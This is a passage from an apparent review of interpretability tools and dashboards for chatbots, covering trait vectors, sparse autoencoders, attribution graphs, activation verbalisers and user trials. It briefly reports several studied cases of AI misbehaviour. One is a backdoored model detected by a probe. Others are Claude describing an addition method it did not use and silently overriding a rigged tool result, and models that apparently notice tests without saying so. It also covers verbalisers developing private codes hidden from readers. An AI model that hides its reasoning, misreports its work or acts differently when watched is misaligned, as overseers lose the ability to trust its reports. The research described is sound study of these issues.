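The steering may have been stronger than anything in a normal conversation, so the experiment shows that socioeconomic status can change an answer but not how often it does. Someone who asked about quitting a job could use the same method to see whether the advice changes when the model treats them as richer. If it does, they would still need to find out whether the model had misjudged their finances.

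### Trait vectors

Researchers can also compute a direction from simple averages, without training a classifier. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a model that behaved harmfully only when the input contained a trigger. The researchers took the average activation for prompts in which the assistant answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answered "no". This direction separated inputs with and without the trigger almost perfectly, though none of the prompts used to compute it contained the trigger. The direction is therefore a good detector, but this result does not show that it causes the behaviour.

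*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used the same idea to measure traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy in a small Llama 3.2 model. The same researchers refined the method with a larger Llama 3.1 model in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026). Both studies displayed the scores in a chat interface.

For each trait, a Claude model wrote five pairs of opposed instructions and 40 questions. For empathy, one instruction called for deep understanding and its opposite called for detachment, and one question was about supporting a friend who had lost a job. Llama answered every question under every instruction, giving 400 answers per trait. Another AI model checked whether the answers showed the intended trait, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the activations within each answer,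 then across all the empathetic answers and, separately, all the unempathetic ones. The empathy vector is the empathetic average minus the unempathetic average.

To score a chatbot, the researchers take the activation at one token and measure how far it extends in the direction of the trait vector. In 2025 they used the last token of the system prompt, which contains the chatbot's standing instructions, and in 2026 the last token of the user's latest message. Both tokens come before the model's reply, so the score predicts the reply's behaviour rather than measuring it.

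The two papers give different formulas. If a is the activation, v the trait vector and |v| its length, they are:

- 2025: score = a · v / |v|
- 2026: score = a · v / |v|²

If v = (3, 4) and a = (6, 2), the length of v is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5, and a · v is 6 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 26. The first formula gives 26 / 5 = 5.2 and the second gives 26 / 25 = 1.04. The activation extends 5.2 units in the direction of v, or 1.04 times the length of v. If v were twice as long, the first score would still be 5.2, but the second would be 0.52. The 2025 paper also mentions normalising the score by the vector's length. If this means dividing by the length a second time, the two methods are the same.

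Dividing by |v|² makes different traits easier to compare, because one unit is then always the difference between the average empathetic answer and the average unempathetic one. But a score of zero may not mean neutral. If the averages were (7, 6) and (4, 2), v would again be (3, 4), and the second formula would give them scores of 1.8 and 0.8. A display that labelled every positive score "empathetic" would then mislabel the unempathetic answers.

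The researchers also rescaled the scores before displaying them, using the highest and lowest scores they could get from extreme prompts, so a displayed value of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the reply will be empathetic. In 2025, they noticed that shorter system prompts produced more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same, so a change in the displayed score could reflect the length of the prompt.

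To validate the scores, they had Claude write new system prompts that expressed each trait at a given level, such as empathy at level 3 out of 10. They then measured how well a straight line fitted the requested levels and the scores, using R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Llama model | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
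| Number of traits | 8 | 6 |
| Requested levels | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Test prompts per trait | 25 | 100 |
| R² | 0.34 (hallucination) to 0.90 | At least 0.90 for every trait |

R² for sycophancy rose from less than 0.6 to at least 0.90. The larger model or the different prompts may have helped, but the new formula can't have, because dividing all of a trait's scores by the same number doesn't change R². The overall comparison also favours the 2026 version because that version left out hallucination, the trait with the worst result in 2025. Only empathy, toxicity and sycophancy appear in both papers.

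In both years, the researchers calculated R² for every layer and chose the layer with the highest value. Some of that layer's advantage could be luck, so its R² might be lower on new prompts.

### What a test against behaviour would need

These validations compare the scores with what the prompts requested, not with how the model behaved. A model told to flatter at level 3 might flatter much more than that, or not at all. A trait vector that responded only to the wording of the instructions could still have a high R².

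In 2026, Karny and colleagues had three people rate a sample of 60 prompts. Their ratings differed from the requested level by an average of 0.99 points on the 10-point scale. This suggests that Claude wrote suitable prompts, but the raters judged only the prompts and not the replies.

The researchers also simulated conversations with user messages meant to elicit each trait. For a chatbot with a standard assistant prompt, the empathy messages raised the empathy score by 0.66, while the sycophancy messages raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The sycophancy messages may not have made the model more sycophantic, or the score may not have reflected the change. Someone would have to examine the replies to tell which.

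A better test would use ordinary conversations and define the trait by behavior that people can observe. For sycophancy, researchers could ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once while insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. For empathy, several people could rate the replies without seeing the scores or the system prompt. Researchers would need to check how much the raters agreed, since a score can't be expected to match inconsistent ratings. They would also have to choose the layer and the scale before looking at the test conversations.

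The score should then be tested against a simpler method, such as having another AI model read the conversation and predict the reply's behaviour. Karny and colleagues prefer activations partly because it might not be obvious from the text that a model is favouring the user's views over the facts. If so, the trait score should predict some sycophantic replies that a reader of the conversation would not.

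Finally, researchers could add the trait vector to the model's activations, or subtract it, and see whether the replies become more or less sycophantic. If they do, the direction influences behaviour as well as predicting it. For the person who asked about quitting a job, the useful test would be to subtract the vector and ask again. If the model still recommended staying, sycophancy would probably not be the reason for the advice, even if the flattery gauge had shown a high reading.

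## Turning internal activity into named concepts, diagrams and sentences

A gauge shows only what someone chose to measure, such as flattery. If the advice about quitting a job depended on something nobody thought to measure, no gauge will show it. Researchers have therefore built methods that start from the activations and look for whatever they contain. These methods can produce a list of named concepts, a diagram of the steps towards an answer, or a few sentences of English.

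### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each feature has its own direction, and there are many more features than numbers in the activation. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2b model that turn each token's activation of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features, most of which are zero for any one token.

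Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations, which in slightly simpler symbols are:

- Encoding: h = f(E × x + b)
- Decoding: x̂ = D × h + c
- Loss: |x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of the values in h)

x is the activation, h is the list of feature values, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training sets the tables of weights E and D and the constants b and c. The function f usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for using features. λ determines how large the penalty is.

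Suppose an activation is (3.2, 4.1) and an autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation perfectly by giving the first two features the values 3.2 and 4.1. The total loss is then just the penalty, which is 0.73 if λ is 0.1. It could instead use only the third feature, with the value 5. The rebuilt activation is then (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total loss of 0.55. Training therefore favours the single feature, although some of the activation is lost. If this feature corresponds to caution, a display could show "caution: 5" instead of two meaningless numbers.

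The equations do not require features to mean anything to people. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low if nobody could interpret a single feature.

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder loses by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model, running the remaining layers and comparing the output with the original. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this at eight layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B, keeping only the strongest features. The model's top choice for the next token stayed the same less than 1% of the time with a rebuilt activation at layer 4, and 67% of the time with one at layer 30.

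They also propose a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's prediction error that is calculated using the features. It is the sum of the error of the model with the rebuilt activation, the average difference between the two models' errors, an allowance for texts that need unfamiliar features, and a statistical margin. The certificate is informative if this total is lower than 17.0 bits, the error from giving every token the same probability. With unlimited test data, the total would be 26.3 bits at layer 4 and 7.2 bits at layer 30. No amount of test data would make the certificate informative at any of the tested layers from 4 to 16, but it was informative at those from 20 to 30.

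The standard for passing is low, since layer 30 passed even though the top choice still changed a third of the time. The failures may be due as much to these autoencoders as to early layers in general, because in GPT-2 Small the choice of layer mattered much less. A certificate also covers only predictions, so a layer could pass even if every feature in it had the wrong name.

### How features get their names

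*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual procedure for describing a feature. Software collects the texts in which the feature is most active, and a language model writes a description of what they have in common. To help score the description, a language model can write new texts that fit it, and researchers then check whether those texts activate the feature. It can also judge which existing texts fit the description, or which of the studied model's outputs fit it when researchers strengthen the feature and when they remove it.

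A feature's name needs more than one score because it can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature is active on the names of famous musicians. The name "musician" is too broad, and would lead the language model to write texts about guitarists that don't activate the feature. "Taylor Swift" is too narrow. Texts about her would activate the feature, but someone using the name to sort existing texts would miss those that name other musicians.

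A name can also score well for the wrong reason. Šekrst and Geld note that the scores can't show whether a name captures what a feature does or only something that tends to occur with it. If a feature for legal language were named "contracts" because most of the sample texts were contracts, people might not notice the mistake until someone asked about a will.

Sometimes the problem is the feature rather than its name. An autoencoder may split one concept into several narrower features, such as one for Texas in general and another for Texas law and government. A display that shows only one of them will understate how active the concept is. Other features still mix unrelated things. Boggust and colleagues found some whose descriptions were long lists of words and punctuation marks with no common theme.

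English descriptions of features are often wordy and inconsistent, so Boggust and colleagues designed a small formal language for writing descriptions, which they call semantic regexes. A semantic regex can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or a category such as colours, and can limit it to a context such as politics. For a feature that responded to the number 54, one English description was 17 words long, while the semantic regex only specified the string "54". The median semantic regex had 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that write English. When the researchers generated descriptions of the same feature from different sample texts, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the English descriptions.

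The researchers then tested whether people understood the descriptions. They showed descriptions of 12 features in GPT-2 Small to 24 AI experts from their own institution. For each feature, the experts had to write three phrases that would activate it and one similar phrase that would not. Semantic regexes worked at least as well as English descriptions for 9 of the 12 features. For instance, one feature responded to "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One expert wrote a sentence about what "expected to" means, thinking it would not activate the feature, but it activated the feature strongly.

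Short descriptions could also mislead. For a feature that responded to days of the week within full sentences, many experts wrote only "Monday", which barely activated it. The researchers had chosen features with accurate descriptions, but the experts, who work with AI, still misunderstood some of them. Non-experts looking at automatically named features would probably do worse.

One solution is to hide features with unreliable names. Dugan and colleagues did this in a program that detects AI-written text. A language model read each feature's description and predicted how active the feature would be in 50 documents. The researchers kept the feature only if the predictions correlated well enough with its real activity. On one test, a version with autoencoders they had adapted to the task had an accuracy of 92.2 out of 100 with or without the filter, while a version with general-purpose autoencoders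 dropped from 88.9 to 80.9. A chatbot display could use the same filter, but users would not see concepts that affected the answer but lacked a reliable name.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. If "child", "savings" and "caution" are all active while a chatbot recommends staying in a job, any of them might be irrelevant. An attribution graph is a diagram that traces which features influenced other features and, eventually, the output.

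In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a replacement model by substituting 30 million features for the multilayer perceptrons. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added "error nodes" for what the features did not reproduce. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to others, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

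One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

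The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, Claude produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the Texas features had contributed to the original answer.

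Another experiment compared a graph with the model's own explanation. Claude correctly added 36 and 59. According to the graph, it used parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

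The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the mismatch wasn't due to a different prompt. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation describes a correct way to add two numbers and would satisfy most people who asked, but the graph shows the model using a different method.

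Graphs can also show steps that aren't in the conversation. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, and features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although nobody had mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor might find the graph useful because it connects the suggestion to a diagnosis they can assess.

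These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. They take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The researchers also simplified the published diagrams heavily, using subjective judgment. A trained reader could find the key steps in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. Even a chatbot user with that training will not spend an hour on each answer.

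Some of this work has since become easier. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate the job after several days spent annotating activations and going through the Dallas graph by hand. The method runs varied prompts about the same concepts and compares how the features respond. More consistent names also help, since two features with the same description are easy to recognise as duplicates. In 2026, Anthropic researchers also used graphs on the larger Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to check ideas they had got more quickly from written descriptions of activations. The figure of one prompt in four, however, is from March 2025 and only covers Claude 3.5 Haiku.

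### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic admits in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for a general audience, that features and graphs "don't speak for themselves". In verbalisation, researchers try to fix this by giving an activation to a second language model, which describes it in words. Huang and colleagues distinguish the main methods by how researchers train the second model.

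| Method | How researchers train the second model | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | They don't | The model's response to a prompt with the activation inserted |
| LatentQA | On questions about activations, with known answers | Answers to questions |
| Activation Oracles | On the same kind of questions and several other tasks | Answers to questions |
| Natural language autoencoders | By rebuilding the activation from the description | A description, without having to ask |

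Patchscopes is the simplest method because it relies on what an ordinary model can already do with an inserted activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the second model works much better.

To train a model with LatentQA, researchers need activations they already know something about. For example, they might instruct a chatbot to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, take activations from later in the conversation, and ask the model being trained how the chatbot engages the user. The right answer mentions paradoxes. Researchers can write such questions only when they know what the activations should contain, and they rarely know this in the cases they most want to investigate.

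In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added more varied training tasks, including predicting the text around an activation, and tested the resulting "oracle" on unfamiliar problems. In one example, they trained a chatbot to play a game in which it hints at a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word from the chatbot's activations.

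A correct answer from an oracle is hard to interpret, though. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. Suppose someone asks an oracle whether the chatbot treated the person with the job question as anxious. The oracle might recover the words "quitting" and "young child" and infer that such a person would be anxious. That answer could be right about the person without being based on how the chatbot treated them.

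Rephrasing a question also changed scores by up to 10% in either direction when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations without using questions, which avoids the problem of leading questions. A verbaliser, a copy of the original model with further training, receives one activation and writes four or five short passages about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original activation, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation contains.

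The researchers score the results by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Scores for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This method has led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as Russian, even before the user wrote "vodka", the only obvious clue. The researchers then suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. It's hard to see what question to an oracle would have revealed this.

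In another case, Claude had to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

### What rebuilding an activation can prove

The same descriptions also include made-up details. For example, one description produced for a text about Korean history included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular set of royal records. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

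The verbaliser's training helps explain why its inventions are so fluent. Without preparation, a verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. A penalty during later training keeps the verbaliser close to this style, so its sentences would sound like a plausible account of a model's thoughts even if they were wrong.

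If a description had nothing to do with the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average, and the score would be about zero. A high score therefore rules out an unrelated description, but it doesn't mean that each sentence is true, because a false detail doesn't lower the score if the reconstructor ignores it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

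Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a publicly released natural language autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its rebuilt activations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. The 2% figure probably underestimates how many claims matter, since the test also often missed a topic that was known to be in the activation. But the score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject rather than the details.

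Worse, the two models could develop a private code in which false words carry real information. The verbaliser might write "red" whenever a buyer is in a hurry, and the reconstructor would learn the meaning, but a person reading the description would think something was red. Dingeto tested standard training in simple artificial scenarios where the true content of every activation was known, and such codes appeared in all five runs. They stopped working when the reconstructor had not been trained with that verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their descriptions of Claude's activations, which worked almost as well after being paraphrased or translated into French.

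Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies it, which a wrong description can also do. Someone who asks for "the Jane Austen novel on the top shelf" may get the right book even if Charlotte Brontë wrote it. Similarly, a description could let the reconstructor find the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

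This matters most for claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. They examined 50 tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of the conversations in 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. The rate rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

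Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But they point out that a state representing artificial wording or a test's format would differ in the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the rate as a probability. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model considers a test 20% likely, though many users would probably read it that way.

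Changing the model's activations provides stronger evidence. In one experiment, a system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and a user asked for an odd number. Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation from the prompt. They rebuilt activations from both versions and used the difference to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it can't have worked simply by promoting those words. The activation evidently affected the choice, although Šekrst and Geld note that it could represent the instructions rather than a belief. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

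Newer versions address some of these problems. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbaliser using the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess. On three families of open models, this limited the growth of invented claims during training without making the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and let the verbaliser use several layers and positions. They tested how useful the descriptions were for auditing a model, such as finding out whether a hint had misled it. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some of the auditing results worse, so a better score for rebuilding activations doesn't guarantee a more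 useful description.

Dingeto suggests changing the original model instead, by training it to keep chosen facts in a form that a probe can read. The probe can then be used to check the verbaliser's claims. In Pythia-160M, a small model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. This only works for facts that someone chose in advance, a limitation that verbalisation was supposed to remove.

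### The same state in three forms

Anthropic's researchers have used all of these methods to examine Claude's activation at the line break in a rhyming couplet, before it has written any of the second line. They gave Claude the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features and graph come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sentence from Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison is about the form of the readouts, not their relative accuracy.

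| Form | What a reader sees at the line break | What happened when researchers intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Named features | "rabbit" and "habit" are active | Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to end the line with "habit" |
| Attribution graph | Sounds that rhyme with "it" lead to "rabbit" and "habit", and these lead to the final word "rabbit" | Steering towards another word changed the ending only at the line break |
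| Description | The text is "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit" | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and steering with the difference, produced "mouse" or "house" about half the time |

The feature list is short but ambiguous. "Rabbit" might be active because the line mentions a carrot, and a non-expert would have no reason to connect it with a word that comes later. The graph shows the connection to rhyme, but someone has to build it first, and the reader has to know what the arrows mean. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

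Anyone can understand the description, but it also quotes a line about "my white jacket, painting in the summer" that appears nowhere in the prompt. The invented line is worded as confidently as the rhyme.

Researchers can test all of these readouts by intervening on the model, so the easily readable ones aren't necessarily less certain. But the readouts differ in how much testing each new one needs. A feature's name stays the same across conversations, so researchers can test it on thousands of texts before any user sees it. The verbaliser writes a new description for every activation, and each one can contain new mistakes. It also writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 200-token reply would take 100,000 tokens.

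Users can't easily do the testing themselves either. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped when people could check them at a glance. A chatbot user can check whether they mentioned a white jacket, but not whether the model had settled on "rabbit" before it began the line, which is the only part of the description they couldn't have learned by reading the conversation.

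## Trials of interfaces that show internals to non-experts

Users can rarely check a readout of a model's internals, so how they interpret it matters a lot. Researchers have run a few trials with non-experts to study this. Some tested dashboards, which display scores next to an ordinary chat. Others tested learning tools, which let people look inside a model to see how it produces text.

### The proposal for AI dashboards

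In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. The chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her as a man (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. She might not have noticed in English, which has no separate forms for addressing men and women.

Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg suspected that the model represented the user's gender internally, and wondered what else it was inferring about the user. In *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), they proposed giving chatbots dashboards like those in cars. They thought two kinds of information would be useful in almost any application, which they called the *user model* and the *system model*. The user model is what the system represents about the person it is talking to,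 such as their age or country, or whether it is judging them unfavourably. For example, someone who asks about quitting a job might see on the dashboard that the chatbot takes them for a teenager. The system model is what the system represents about itself, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact.

Viégas and Wattenberg expected the readings to be unreliable at times, and saw this as a reason to show them. A Tesla's screen shows the cars around it, and at a traffic light the cars on the screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the Tesla tracks its surroundings imperfectly. Similarly, an unsteady reading could warn a user that the chatbot can't classify the user as an adult or a child.

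Users can check some readings more easily than others. A driver can look out of the window to see where the other cars are, and a chatbot's user knows their own age. But if a flattery gauge jumps around, the user has nothing to compare it with and can't tell whether the model is unstable or the gauge is faulty.

Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument tentative and untested. Two years later, in *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), they pointed to a working prototype from their lab and argued that a few important readings might give users enough transparency. They also thought dashboards could lead to safety standards, just as speed limits are only practical if drivers have speedometers. They considered the risk that someone seeking harmful output could use the readings to see which messages were working, but expected the benefits to be greater.

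Few such dashboards exist. The review by Huang and colleagues lists eleven interfaces, of which three are for lay users (TalkTuner and the two versions of Neural Transparency). The list is a set of examples, so it can't be used to estimate how common such interfaces are. It also leaves out the learning tools. People who worked on all three lay interfaces helped write the review.

### TalkTuner and the user model

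TalkTuner, the prototype by Chen and colleagues, shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a panel beside the chat and updates them as the conversation goes on. According to Weaver, even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult. Users can also set an attribute themselves and see how the answers change.

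Nineteen people, most of them highly educated, tried the prototype. After six turns of conversation, its estimates were right 78% of the time. The probes that produced them had scored 94% to 98% on conversations written by language models, so they did worse with real people. Accuracy also differed between men and women, so some users had more reason than others to trust a reading. When Viégas and Wattenberg presented the prototype at a workshop in 2025, some participants worried that such probes detect stereotypes, and one proposal was to test them on real conversations.

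A wrong estimate can mean that the chatbot misjudged the user or that the probe misread the chatbot. In the first case, the dashboard has revealed a mistake that the user may want to correct. In the second, the user would be correcting a mistake the chatbot never made. The 78% therefore measures how well the chatbot and the probe together identified people, not how faithfully the dashboard showed the chatbot's own estimate.

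Participants wanted to see the dashboard, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7. Seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Some also felt uneasy or worried about their privacy. One described "an uncomfortable element to thinking that AI is analyzing who I am". Another said that if the chatbot was always going to have a model of them, they would rather see and adjust it. These reactions are compatible because people were disturbed by the chatbot's guesses about them, which it would make even without the dashboard.

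Some participants found biases in the chatbot's answers. Trust rose for some and fell for others, and either change could be reasonable. A person who finds that the advice depends on the income the chatbot assumes they have has good reason to trust it less. A study that reported only the average change in trust could have missed these opposite changes.

People using TalkTuner could change what the dashboard showed about them, and could check it because they knew their own age and education. The trial was too small to show how common any of their reactions are. It studied people's attitudes and what they discovered, but did not test whether the dashboard would help them tell good advice from bad.

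### A personality chart for a chatbot

The first Neural Transparency trial tested a display of the system model. Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Participants predicted which traits their instructions would produce. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart with a wedge for each trait, with longer wedges for higher scores. The chart grouped desirable traits in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. The others saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to talk to their chatbot and could revise its instructions during that time.

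People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05, but it made little difference to what they did.

| Average | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

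Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The finished chatbots also had similar trait scores in both groups, so people who could see how much flattery their instructions would produce did not end up with chatbots that flattered less.

Karny and colleagues concluded that the chart increased trust, but their evidence for this is weak. The group with the chart already reported slightly more trust before the conversation, and the growth in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also made seven comparisons of people's answers after the conversation or of how those answers had changed. If the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one statistically significant result.

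Even if trust did increase, the chart's contents might have played no part. No participants saw a chart with meaningless scores for comparison, and in other experiments empty explanations have seemed to raise trust.

One participant had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart gave these little weight, and then saw the chatbot present false information. This suggests how the chart could help, but it is a single case, and the score for hallucination was the least reliable of the eight.

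The task may also have been too easy. Karny and colleagues point out that most sensible instructions produce an acceptable supportive chatbot, so people had little reason to act on the chart. The chart might matter more to someone who had to keep a particular trait out of the chatbot.

The researchers found that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse, and took this as a sign that people need such tools. Participants expected more honesty and humour than the scores indicated, and less flattery and seriousness. But their predictions were far from random, and those for empathy had a correlation of 0.68 with the scores. The errors may partly come from how the scale was set. The researchers used extreme prompts to define its ends, and a person who predicts empathy of 8 out of 10 is not thinking of those prompts.

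### When the display is also the answer key

In 2026, Karny and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 246 people, of a chart that could update during a conversation. Participants read a chatbot's instructions, rated it on six traits, talked to it for ten minutes, and rated it again. In the first session, nobody had a chart. In the second, 81 people still had none, 85 had a chart calculated once from the instructions, and 80 had a chart that updated after every message. The updating chart came with a graph of how a trait had changed and alerts about the largest change. One chatbot was an ordinary assistant, and the other was instructed to show opinions and play any character the user proposed.

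The researchers measured each person's error by comparing their ratings with the trait scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. They squared the difference for each trait, averaged the six squares and took the square root.

Compared with no chart, either chart reduced this error by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) before the conversation and about a third afterwards. The second figure is based on the main measure, which compared the later ratings with the chatbot's average scores over the whole conversation. On that measure, the updating chart was also better than the fixed one by about a third of a standard deviation, but it was not significantly better when the researchers used the first or last scores instead. The benefit of having a chart came mostly from the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

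The charts displayed the same scores that counted as correct. In the first task, people with a chart could see these scores next to the form while they filled in their ratings. Karny and colleagues accept that this task mainly tested whether people could read the chart. They argue that the later ratings required more than copying, because people had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation.

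That is true of the updating chart, but someone can average a series of readings without learning anything about the chatbot. If the researchers had displayed random numbers and then compared people's ratings with those numbers, people who had watched the chart would still have come closer to them than people who hadn't. The trial shows that non-experts can read such a chart, remember it and let it change their judgement. Whether it made their judgement of the chatbot's behaviour more accurate depends on whether the scores were right.

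One participant in the trial asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. They judged it by its replies instead of the chart, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest rating for empathy, but its average empathy score was −0.38. Even if their other five ratings had matched the scores exactly, this gap would have given them an error of 0.56. The researchers classed this person as poorly calibrated, although they acknowledged that the replies seemed supportive on the surface.

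In another case, the score matched the person's impression. Someone with the fixed chart saw a very slightly positive reading for empathy but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The score had fallen to −0.65 when they changed the subject to personal finance, but their chart still showed the starting value.

In the first session, people's average error rose after ten minutes of conversation with the chatbots, from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't learn a model's underlying behaviour from its output. But if people agree less with a score once they have seen the behaviour it is meant to predict, some of the error may come from the score itself.

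The researchers could settle much of this by having other people rate the same conversations without seeing the scores. If participants with a chart came closer to those ratings than participants without one, the chart would have helped them understand the chatbot.

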